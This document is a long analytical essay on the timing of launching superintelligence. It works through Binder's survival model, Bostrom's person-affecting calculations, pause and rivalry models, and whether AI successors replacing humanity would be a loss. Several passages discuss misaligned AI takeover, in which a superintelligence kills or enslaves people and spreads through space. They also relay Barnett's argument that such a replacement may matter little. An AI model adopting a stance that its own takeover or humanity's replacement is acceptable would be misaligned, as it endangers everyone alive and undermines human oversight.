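It also assumes that the safety we gain will last. If humanity still faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year after a successful launch, its expected future would be about 1,000 years, as in Thorstad's calculation, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth about ten years of delay instead of ten million.

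### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's result gives the longest delay that a given gain in safety could justify. It doesn't determine when to launch, because further safety becomes harder to gain and waiting has its own dangers. Damon Binder published a simple model of this trade-off in 2021, and Gan applies the same reasoning to the pace of AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

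Binder assumes that a successful launch makes humanity safe for good and that a failed one causes extinction. (Whether a takeover by AI should count as extinction is a separate question.) The only aim is to maximise the probability of survival. Let d be the background risk per year, and suppose that launch risk starts at q₀ and falls at a rate r. After t years the launch risk is q = q₀e^(−rt), and humanity is still alive with probability e^(−dt). If we launch then, the overall probability of survival is

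P = e^(−dt) × (1 − q)

As we wait, P changes at the rate

e^(−dt) × [rq − d(1 − q)]

Here rq is how fast the launch risk is falling, and d(1 − q) is the chance per year that something else kills us before a launch that would have succeeded. We should keep waiting while rq is larger. The two are equal when

q = d / (r + d)

and this is the launch risk at which we should stop waiting. The wait lasts ln(q₀/q) / r years.

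Suppose that launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so r = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, we should launch when the launch risk is about 0.9%, after some 38 years. If the background risk is 1% a year, we should launch at about 8.7%, after some 17 years. The table adds other cases with the same starting risk. Its figures come from putting illustrative numbers into the formula. They aren't forecasts, and none of them are Binder's.

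| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk when we should launch | Wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 10% | 0.001% | 102 years | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.14% | 8 years | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.4% | 5 years | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.0% | 170 years | 77% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 3 months | 50% |

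The background risk in the top row is an upper estimate of the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) takes this estimate from earlier research. A background risk of 0.1% or 1% would have to come almost entirely from dangers that people create, such as war or engineered diseases.

In this model, the starting risk of a launch has no effect on how much risk we should finally accept, unless it is already below the threshold. At a starting risk of 5%, for example, with a background risk of 1% and launch risk falling by 10% a year, we should launch at once. People argue a great deal about how dangerous a launch would be today, but with the other numbers from the 38-year example, someone who puts the risk at 90% should wait less than six years longer than someone who puts it at 50%. The background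 risk and the speed of safety research matter more.

Launching too early can also do more harm than launching too late by the same number of years. In the 38-year example, launching twenty years too early lowers the chance of survival from 95.4% to 90.8%, while launching twenty years too late lowers it only to 94.3%.

If the future would last a billion years, each year of delay also loses a billionth of it, which has the same effect as raising d by one in a billion. This makes almost no difference to the table. Even with no background risk, we should launch after about 170 years, when launch risk has fallen to one in 100 million. So a person who accepts Bostrom's argument should be willing to wait 10 million years to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, but they would hardly ever have a reason to wait that long.

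On the impersonal perspective, the people who die during the delay also count. Bostrom puts the number at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 2.4 billion over 38 years. But in this example, waiting raises the chance of survival by 45 percentage points. If survival would lead to even 10¹⁶ future lives, that increase adds 4.5 × 10¹⁵ expected lives, almost two million times the number of people who die during the delay.

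Binder's assumption that a successful launch ends all danger is more doubtful. Suppose a launch only lowers the yearly risk from d to m, and a year after the launch is worth k times as much as a year before it. The threshold is then (d − m/k) / (r + d). If k is 1 and the launch halves the background risk, we should accept only half as much launch risk as we would under Binder's assumption. If k is 1 and the launch doesn't lower the background risk at all, we should never launch. If a launch would lead to the enormous populations in Bostrom's estimates, k is so large that m/k is close to zero and the threshold barely changes.

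Binder also pointed out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. In our example, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch at a risk of 8.7%, even if humanity's background risk was only 0.1% a year and the right threshold was therefore 0.9%. He worried that publishing a safety technique could then increase the danger, by making a launch safe enough for such a government but not for humanity. The technique would have this effect only if, without it, the government would have waited until a launch was much safer, or somebody would have stopped the government first.

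### State risks, step risks and the order of technologies

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes "state risks", which accumulate as long as we remain in a vulnerable condition, from "step risks", which come from a particular transition. Background risk is a state risk and launch risk is a step risk. If we take twice as long to develop superintelligence, we face twice as many years in which a nuclear war could start, but still only one launch. State risks are therefore a reason to hurry, while a step risk is a reason to take more time only if we use that time to make the step safer.

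The same chapter recommends differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from nature or from other technologies. This principle is more plausible if we accept Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, roughly that people will eventually develop every important basic technology unless research stops. In that case, we may be able to choose the order in which technologies arrive, but not which ones eventually do. In Binder's model, safety research makes launch risk fall faster, and a vaccine against engineered diseases lowers the background risk. Both raise the chance of survival without requiring anyone to decide whether overall progress is too fast.

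Faster computer hardware does neither. According to Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 27*, a large surplus of computing power might let an AI improve very quickly once developers found the right software. People would then have less time to respond and would find it harder to limit the hardware the AI could use. Cheap hardware would also help small projects compete, which would probably care less about safety. The one advantage Bostrom saw is that a very fast transition is more likely to leave a single decision-maker in control.

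His opposition to faster hardware depends on his belief that the state risks of waiting are low compared with the step risk of launching. In the last row of the table, where the background risk is high and safety research achieves little, we should launch within months. Faster hardware would then be good if inadequate hardware were the only obstacle.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections Grace includes in her notes, also doubted Bostrom's claim that we already have enough hardware for most of the uses that help people communicate and deliberate. People in the 1800s would have been wrong to say the same about machines.

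### The case for a high background risk

Amodei's main objection uses the Great Filter. We can detect about 10²² stars but have never seen a sign of an alien civilization, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely hard to pass. That step could be the origin of life, which we have already passed. But if it is still ahead of us, something probably destroys civilizations at about our stage. A superintelligence that killed its makers and then spread through space would be as visible as a successful civilization, so it can't explain why we see no sign of either. Amodei concluded that we should worry less about AI and more about whatever comes before it, including dangers that nobody has thought of.

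If we thought there was a 99% chance that some other danger would kill us within a century, d would be about 4.6% a year. In our example, we should then launch after less than five years, at a risk of about 30%. This is a large change, but the argument gives us little reason to expect that launching early would save us. If civilizations at our stage could escape the filter that way, some presumably would have, and we don't see them either. Commenters on Grace's notes also replied that the dangers we know about don't seem deadly enough to stop nearly every civilization, which suggests that the hard step is behind us. Another reply was that a superintelligence might destroy its makers without ever spreading through space, so AI could be the filter after all.

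Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more general argument for speed. They assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If the risk is 0.1% a year over a century of progress, the total risk is about 10%, but making the same progress twice as fast reduces it to about 5%. If progress stopped, any constant yearly risk would eventually lead to catastrophe. Even if the world of 1924 was safer than ours, a civilization that kept returning to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time.

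In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a short online discussion, one reader objects that the argument for moving faster probably fails if the danger ahead has a high enough peak. But however high the peak is, we face less total risk if we spend less time there. The argument does fail if the peak is a step risk, meaning a one-time risk that doesn't shrink just because we move faster, or if we could use the time before the peak to prepare.

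Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge both limits. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. They also consider a case where the risk at time t equals the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², because safety measures improve over time however fast technology advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has a 14% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, a catastrophe is certain. Superintelligence resembles this case if safety research mainly needs time, but not if it mainly needs more advanced AI systems to study.

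In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that we should launch superintelligence early, because their basic model doesn't cover the risk of a launch that becomes safer as we wait.

### Pauses and rivals

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom said that the impersonal analysis he had left for later "might never get done". In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this infuriating and argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the rest. Binder's formula shows that a basic impersonal analysis needs only a few lines. The difficult part is estimating r and d, which ethical reasoning cannot determine.

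Gan judges policies first by the probability of catastrophe and makes no allowance for people who die of old age during a delay, though he doesn't use the word "impersonal". He models the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything. In his model, a month's pause is worthwhile if the safety research done that month reduces later risk by more than the risk existing AI systems pose during the pause.

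In Gan's main example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. A pause at the start helps a lot because the existing systems are fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still ahead. A twelve-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe to 15%. After about month 16, an extra month of research at the usual level does more harm than good, because the systems are already dangerous and little of the period is left for the research to make safer. Starting the pause later can be better if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early results lose much of their value over time. With both effects, the best starting time is about month nine.

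These numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If the research achieved nothing, one of the slowdowns that Gan considers would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would be around for longer. Bostrom adds that the background risk could rise as AI approaches human ability, for instance if it helped people make new bioweapons or led to a major war.

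Computing power left unused during a pause is another worry, because developers might advance very quickly once the pause ended. Gan finds that this speed could help, since developers would spend less time with each dangerous system. But this finding assumes that a capability gain is no more dangerous when it happens fast, which many people who worry about AI would deny.

The pauses in Gan's model last about a year, while the waits in the table often last decades. Competition is the main reason for the difference. The AI Futures Project thinks the closest rival could catch up in roughly twelve months if the leading developers stopped, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same estimate in a model where a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after that time. If a careful developer would launch at a risk of 10% and a careless rival at 30%, a pause that hands the lead to the rival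 triples the risk.

Fear of catastrophe may not stop a rival from launching. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would harm every competitor no matter who caused it, so its size doesn't affect when each chooses to launch. No competitor can therefore secure the long waits that the impersonal perspective often recommends by patience alone. That would take an agreement among everyone who could launch.

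In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. With a starting risk of 50%, that delay of about 14 years is best in Binder's model if launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is about 1.4%. The same delay is best if launch risk falls by 31% a year and the background risk is only 0.1%. People with quite different beliefs about the dangers could therefore support the same date.

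### Never launching

If we need superintelligence to settle space or to survive the dangers of other technologies, never launching it would permanently curtail humanity's potential. That would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even if nobody died as a result. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* mentions the worry that a pause could become permanent.

In the extreme case of Binder's model, where launch risk never falls, r is zero and the threshold is d/d, or 100%. We should then launch immediately even if we are 99% sure that superintelligence will kill everyone, because any constant background risk eventually makes extinction certain, and a 1% chance of permanent safety is better than none. This can make sense on the total view. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, we can expect about 10¹¹ more lives without superintelligence, while a 1% chance of 10¹⁶ lives gives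 an expected 10¹⁴. But this conclusion assumes there is no other way to become safe, and anyone who distrusts small probabilities of vast value has good reason to doubt it.

Whether a temporary pause is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to become permanent. Suppose that never launching is as bad as extinction. In our example with a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 38 years raises the chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so the pause is worth it unless it has more than a 48% chance of becoming permanent. But if launch risk is only 5% today, the best pause lasts 16 years and raises the chance of survival from 95% to 97.5%. Launching now is then better if the pause has even a 3% chance of becoming permanent. The risk of a permanent pause should therefore matter most to people who already think that superintelligence would be fairly safe.

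Treating a permanent pause as equivalent to extinction also exaggerates the loss, since people would go on living good lives, perhaps for a very long time. A pause is also permanent only if every later generation keeps it, whereas extinction is irreversible. But even a temporary pause could do permanent harm. At a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 39% chance of dying out during a 500-year pause. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on the launch risk at which a pause would end, if they could also agree on how to measure that risk.

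## Weighing delay against extinction risk when only existing people count

A 38-year delay is trivial compared with a future of a billion years, but many existing people would not live to see the launch. This is why Bostrom's person-affecting arguments of 2003 and 2014, which leave out possible people, gave existing people a reason to hurry.

Katja Grace replied in *Superintelligence 27* that caution should return once people have even a modest chance of very long lives. Suppose we can expect 40 more years of life without a new technology and 1,400 with it, the figures Bostrom later used. If only the technology can give us 1,400 years, trying it raises our life expectancy as long as it has less than a 97% chance of killing us. If we already have a 10% chance of living that long without it, the limit falls to 87%. With a 50% chance it falls to 49%, and with a 90% chance to 10%. So the argument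 for speed is strong only while existing people have little chance of very long lives without the technology. Bostrom accepts this. In an online discussion of his 2026 paper, he wrote that if we could somehow become safe, both individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favour a much slower pace.

### Now or never

The 2026 paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease who will probably die within months without the operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use. He answers the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by arguing that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

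Bostrom's figure of 40 years is roughly the difference between the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73, and its median age, a little over 30. The figure of 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. Someone with a constant 0.07% annual risk of death would live for 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. This assumes that medicine abolishes ageing but accidents and violence continue to kill people at today's rate. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives the figure as 1,200 to 1,400 years.

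If the launch risk is x, launching now increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 97.1%. With 1,200 years, the limit would be 96.7%, so the exact lifespan hardly matters. It matters much more whether a successful launch brings very long lives at all, and to how many people. One reader asked why the paper assumes that everyone would get the treatment, when perhaps only billionaires would. The first four rows of the table are Bostrom's, and the last two apply the same calculation to the reader's question.

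| What a successful launch brings | Highest launch risk that still raises expected well-being |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years for everyone | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years for everyone, each twice as good as a year now | 98.6% |
| 60 years for everyone | 33.3% |
| 60 years for everyone, each ten times as good | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years for one person in ten, 40 for the rest | 77% |
| 1,400 years for one person in a hundred, 40 for the rest | 25% |

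The calculation also assumes that every failed launch kills everyone immediately. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some people, in which case we could accept an even higher probability of misalignment. Another reader pointed out that it might instead keep people alive in servitude or misery. If one failure in ten left everyone alive for 1,400 years, each as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable probability of failure would fall from 97% to 88%.

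### When existing people should launch

Few people propose never launching superintelligence, and the more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make it safer. Bostrom assumes that each person has a constant yearly risk of dying, m₀, which falls to m₁ after a successful launch. With his life expectancies, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. Launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. If we launch after t years, an existing person can expect to live for

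E = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. E is highest when launch risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and the time this takes is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

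Binder's threshold has almost the same form as Bostrom's, but it uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of an individual's yearly risk of death. The individual risk is usually much larger, which is why existing people should be in more of a hurry.

In the earlier example, launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so r ≈ 0.105. The threshold is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or about 19%, and launch risk reaches it after 9.4 years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. On the impersonal perspective, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, we should wait 38 years and launch at a risk of 0.9%. By then 61% of the people in Bostrom's model would have died. Average life expectancy for everyone in the model, counted from today, would be only about 560 years, which is less than if we launched immediately at a risk of 50%. But launching after 9.4 years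 instead of 38 lowers humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 81%.

The table gives the best wait for other cases.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
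| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's version has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The optimal delay is longest when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves quickly, a short delay brings most of the benefit, and if it doesn't improve at all, delay achieves nothing.

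Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and the death rate is a good reason not to. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives people 40 more years on average, but it would kill 200 million of the eight billion people alive in the first year. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which is only 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The current rate is lower than 2.5% because most deaths come late in life. The best launch date depends on the death rate around the time of the launch. At 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of nearly 20 years and a launch risk of about 6%. The right wait for existing people is probably a few years shorter, since their death rate will rise as they age. That is still much shorter than 38 years, but about twice as long as the model's answer at 2.5%.

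### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The next table shows how each change affects the 50% example under his constant death rate. The last column gives the highest launch risk that existing people should accept if they had to launch now or never.

| Assumptions | Wait | Launch risk at that date | Limit if now or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
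| Later years count 3% less per year | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| The same, but ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% | 94% |
| Discounting, twice as good, and extra years add less and less | 8.4 years | 21% | Between 50% and 80% |

Discounting reduces the 97% figure the most. At 3% a year, a life of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and a life of 40 years is worth about 18. The potential gain is then less than twice what we would be risking. If launch risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait under the formula is 612 years. Nobody alive today would see that launch, so this in effect means never launching.

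If life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting shortens the wait instead, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner. When life after the launch is twice as good, a discount rate of 1.5% gives a wait of 7.7 years and a rate of 5% gives 5.7. Still, no improvement in this example is large enough to justify launching immediately. With a 3% discount rate, we should wait about three and a half years even if life after the launch were a million times better. Life before the launch would then hardly count, so all that would matter is the chance of reaching the life after it, which a short wait improves.

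The last row accounts for caution about risk. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately, even with a small bonus for accepting. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. Using this formula lengthens the wait by less than two years.

### The old, the sick and the young

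The best launch date for the average person can be a bad one for almost everybody. Somebody with ten years left to live has about a 10% risk of dying each year. With this risk in the formula, the threshold in the 50% example is 48%, and this person should want to launch within about four months.

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, by contrast, should prefer to wait for about thirty years. Her yearly risk of dying is already the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes everyone would have after a successful launch, so at first, waiting another year adds almost nothing to her risk of death. When she is fifty, the launch risk will be about 2% and falling by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Her yearly risk of dying will be about 0.3%, and a launch could lower it by roughly as much as another year's wait would lower the launch risk.

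Bostrom argues that if we give priority to the worst off, we should launch earlier. Sick, old and poor people have less to lose if a launch fails, and the sick and the old are also the least able to wait for better odds. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, because life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest.

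We could also give priority to the young because they have had less life. Bostrom tests this by imagining two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would keep them alive until 50, when there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, and thinks that if age affects priority at all, we should consider a person's total lifespan.

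Bostrom gives more attention to what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. Someone with this view would want a significantly later launch, since the old would have little to gain from it and the young could lose the ordinary lifespan they expect. Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view confuse age with illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence about the value of a ninth century of life, on which most of the 1,400-year calculation depends.

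Bostrom thinks concern for relatives makes little difference because its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want it sooner for hers.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom also divides the wait before launching a superintelligence into two phases. The first lasts until a system is ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the actual system and use it to help with the research. In his first scenario, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for one year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

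The first 1.3 years of this pause remove nearly half of the risk, while the next five remove less than a quarter of what is left. If such a system were available today, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80%.

These quick gains are also a reason to reach the pause sooner, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, during which launch risk would fall by 5% a year from 50%. If we could choose the length of both phases, the best plan would be to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

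The advice depends on the assumption that research speeds up so much once the system exists, which nobody has measured. It also depends on people being able to study a finished system without much danger. If near-superintelligent systems doubled everyone's yearly risk of dying during the pause, the best pause for a starting risk of 80% would shorten from 6.3 years to 2.6.

A medical breakthrough would justify a longer pause. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most of us could still expect to be alive. Several readers complained that the paper gives no estimate of how likely this is, even though so much depends on it. He replied that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI might speed it up even before superintelligence. He also thinks there is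 a decent chance that existing cryonics methods freeze bodies well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone uses them.

In another version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and run a new safety test each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average launch risk from 15% to 12%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results allow an early launch, but the risk is slightly higher.

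Bostrom cares about who imposes the pause as well as how long it lasts. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could outlast its purpose or move the work into the military, and an international ban might never end. People who paused too early and saw no benefit might also refuse to pause again when it mattered.

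### What the patient wants

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom writes about gambling with everyone's life and doesn't mention consent. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that the average person, asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests when the gamble carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

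Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related complaint that in the surgery analogy a utilitarian planner decides whether to operate, and the patient's wishes play no part. Bostrom answered that a patient would presumably make the final decision, but that somebody can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't help much with consent, because nobody can opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery. The healthy 20-year-old would have the operation on the same day as the dying man, even though it is in her interest to wait.

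Kulveit also pointed out that people want things for the world as well as for themselves, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but said that this wish belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside, and that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct.

This is close to the answer Haggstrom predicted. He calls the paper's statement that it adopts only one perspective a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy readers draw from the calculations. The complaint seems unfair to the method, since philosophers often work out what a theory implies without accepting it, and it is clear from the paper's subtitle that it is about existing people. But the complaint has some force against the surgery analogy, which Bostrom presents as the appropriate one without restricting it to existing people. From the impersonal perspective, the patient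 is humanity, which replaces its members as they die. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, this patient can expect to live another thousand years without the operation.

One critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. Suppose people in the Middle Ages, with 40 years left to live, had found a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. Drinking it would have raised their life expectancy from 40 years to 70, and we would almost certainly not exist. On a strict person-affecting view, they should have drunk it. Most of us would probably disagree, and our own interest in existing is not the only reason.

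Even a small concern for later generations delays the launch by years. Another reader reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for future generations. With launch risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every wait in the table grew by at least four years. In the 50% example, the same sacrifice lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cuts the launch risk from 19% to about 6%. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival rises from 81% to 92%, close to the 95% maximum for any launch date.

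### Killing 97% of people for certain

In a footnote, Bostrom says we could read the launch risk more generally as the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. A reader noticed that the model then scores a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. If survivors live 1,400 years, the average in both cases is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. This is more than the average of 40 years without a launch, so the model scores both launches as improvements. The reader thought nearly everybody would find the first launch morally horrific.

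Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he didn't mean to call a 97% risk acceptable. He also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently even if they score the same. Killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. It would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, whereas everyone shares the same fate under a risk of extinction.

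The cases do differ in inequality, but that is an odd reason to prefer the one where everybody probably dies. The distinction between killing and allowing technology to progress would be a better defense for a government that declines to ban superintelligence than for the developer who launches it.

The reader's reply relies on the same point as Parfit's example of the 99% war. If 3% of people survive, they can have descendants and rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think that a 97% chance of extinction is worse than certain death for 97% of people. If we reject the certain deaths as monstrous, we should reject the gamble too. The same reasoning applies to the more moderate results. In the 50% example, launching at a 19% risk would be no better than a launch certain to kill 1.5 billion people.

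A defender of the person-affecting perspective can answer that almost all of those people would otherwise die within a lifetime. Governments approve vaccines and roads that they know will kill some people, because these save many more. But a vaccine that killed one person in five would need extraordinary benefits, and we would normally let people refuse it. So the example gives us most reason to distrust the model when nobody has asked the people at risk.

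### Running the model again

The same reader also worried that the delay would never end. Suppose the best wait according to the model is three years. A year later, some people have died and others have been born, but the average person can still expect to live for 40 more years. If we run the model again, the best wait will still be three years, and the same will happen every time we rerun it.

Recalculating later gives the same launch date, because launch risk falls during the wait. The threshold depends only on the two death rates and the speed of safety research, so it stays at 19% in the 50% example. After one year, the starting risk is 45%, and the formula gives 8.4 more years instead of 9.4.

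More realistic versions allow some delay. With actual death rates, people alive today would want to launch at a somewhat higher risk as they grew older, but each new calculation also counts the children born since the last one, who can wait longer. In the 50% example, this moves the launch from about 17 years away to about 20. There is a similar effect when extra years add less and less value. Someone who starts at a risk of 50% plans to launch at 21%, but someone who starts at 20% plans to wait about another year, until the risk is 18%. Neither effect postpones the launch indefinitely.

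The delay could become endless if safety research kept promising a 10% improvement each year and never delivered it. Bostrom describes two other ways this could happen. People often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, so they may postpone the launch each time the day arrives. Or each new group of leaders may be neither very old nor very sick, and so have its own reasons to wait for decades. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. These are also the actors best able to enforce a long pause.

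## Deciding whether AI successors count as future generations

Someone who gives living people no priority over future people has no obvious reason to give humans priority over other minds whose lives are just as good. Bostrom's largest estimates of the future consist almost entirely of minds running on computers, and his definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, not to humans. A superintelligence that killed everyone might itself count as Earth-originating intelligent life. On the impersonal perspective, we therefore have to ask whether such a takeover would leave nobody to live in the future or only change who lives in it.

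### A catastrophe of replacement

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, contrasts an AI takeover with an asteroid strike. A large enough asteroid could kill all humans and prevent complex life from evolving again, so that nobody from Earth ever settled space. But AI systems that killed us would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and spread, which Barnett calls a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not prevent the 10²³ lives that Bostrom wanted to protect.

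If Barnett is right, the enormous numbers of future lives cancel out of the comparison, leaving only the trade-off for living people. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points, because it would prevent 800 million expected deaths and about 62 million people die in a year. He would not accept a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point, because it would prevent only 80 million expected deaths while more than 600 million people would die in that time.

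Human extinction from other causes might not leave the future empty either. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill thinks another species would probably develop a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He also gives a roughly even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't. If each chance is 50% and they are independent, there is a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. Preventing our extinction is then worth only a quarter as much as it would be if nobody replaced us, provided these other civilisations would be as good as ours. An AI takeover could even be worse than an asteroid that killed everyone. According to Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), AIs with worthless goals might spread through space and take resources that aliens would have used well.

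So the case for delay also requires the premise that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and how long a delay is justified depends on how much worse. If a is the value of the AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a future under human control, then lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (1 − a) of the human future. The table shows how long a delay this justifies if the future would last a billion years and the delay lowers the risk from 1% to zero. The table doesn't account for the people who die during the delay.

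| Value of the AI civilisation (a) | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| −100% (as bad as ours would be good) | 20 million years |
| 0 | 10 million years |
| 50% | 5 million years |
| 90% | 1 million years |
| 99.9999% | 10 years |
| 100% or more | None |

The premise can therefore be modest, because Bostrom's argument supports a very long delay even if we expect the AI civilisation to be 90% as good as ours. The argument fails if we have no idea which would be better. Someone who thinks the AI civilisation is equally likely to be 10% better or 10% worse expects a to be 100%, and can decide only by the interests of living people. Barnett's view is close to this one.

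### Would the successors be worth having?

Bostrom calls a technologically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit "a Disneyland without children". If the AIs that replaced us were not conscious, many people would say their civilisation had no value, however much it built. Barnett thinks this worry assumes, without justification, that biological matter has some special quality that computers lack.

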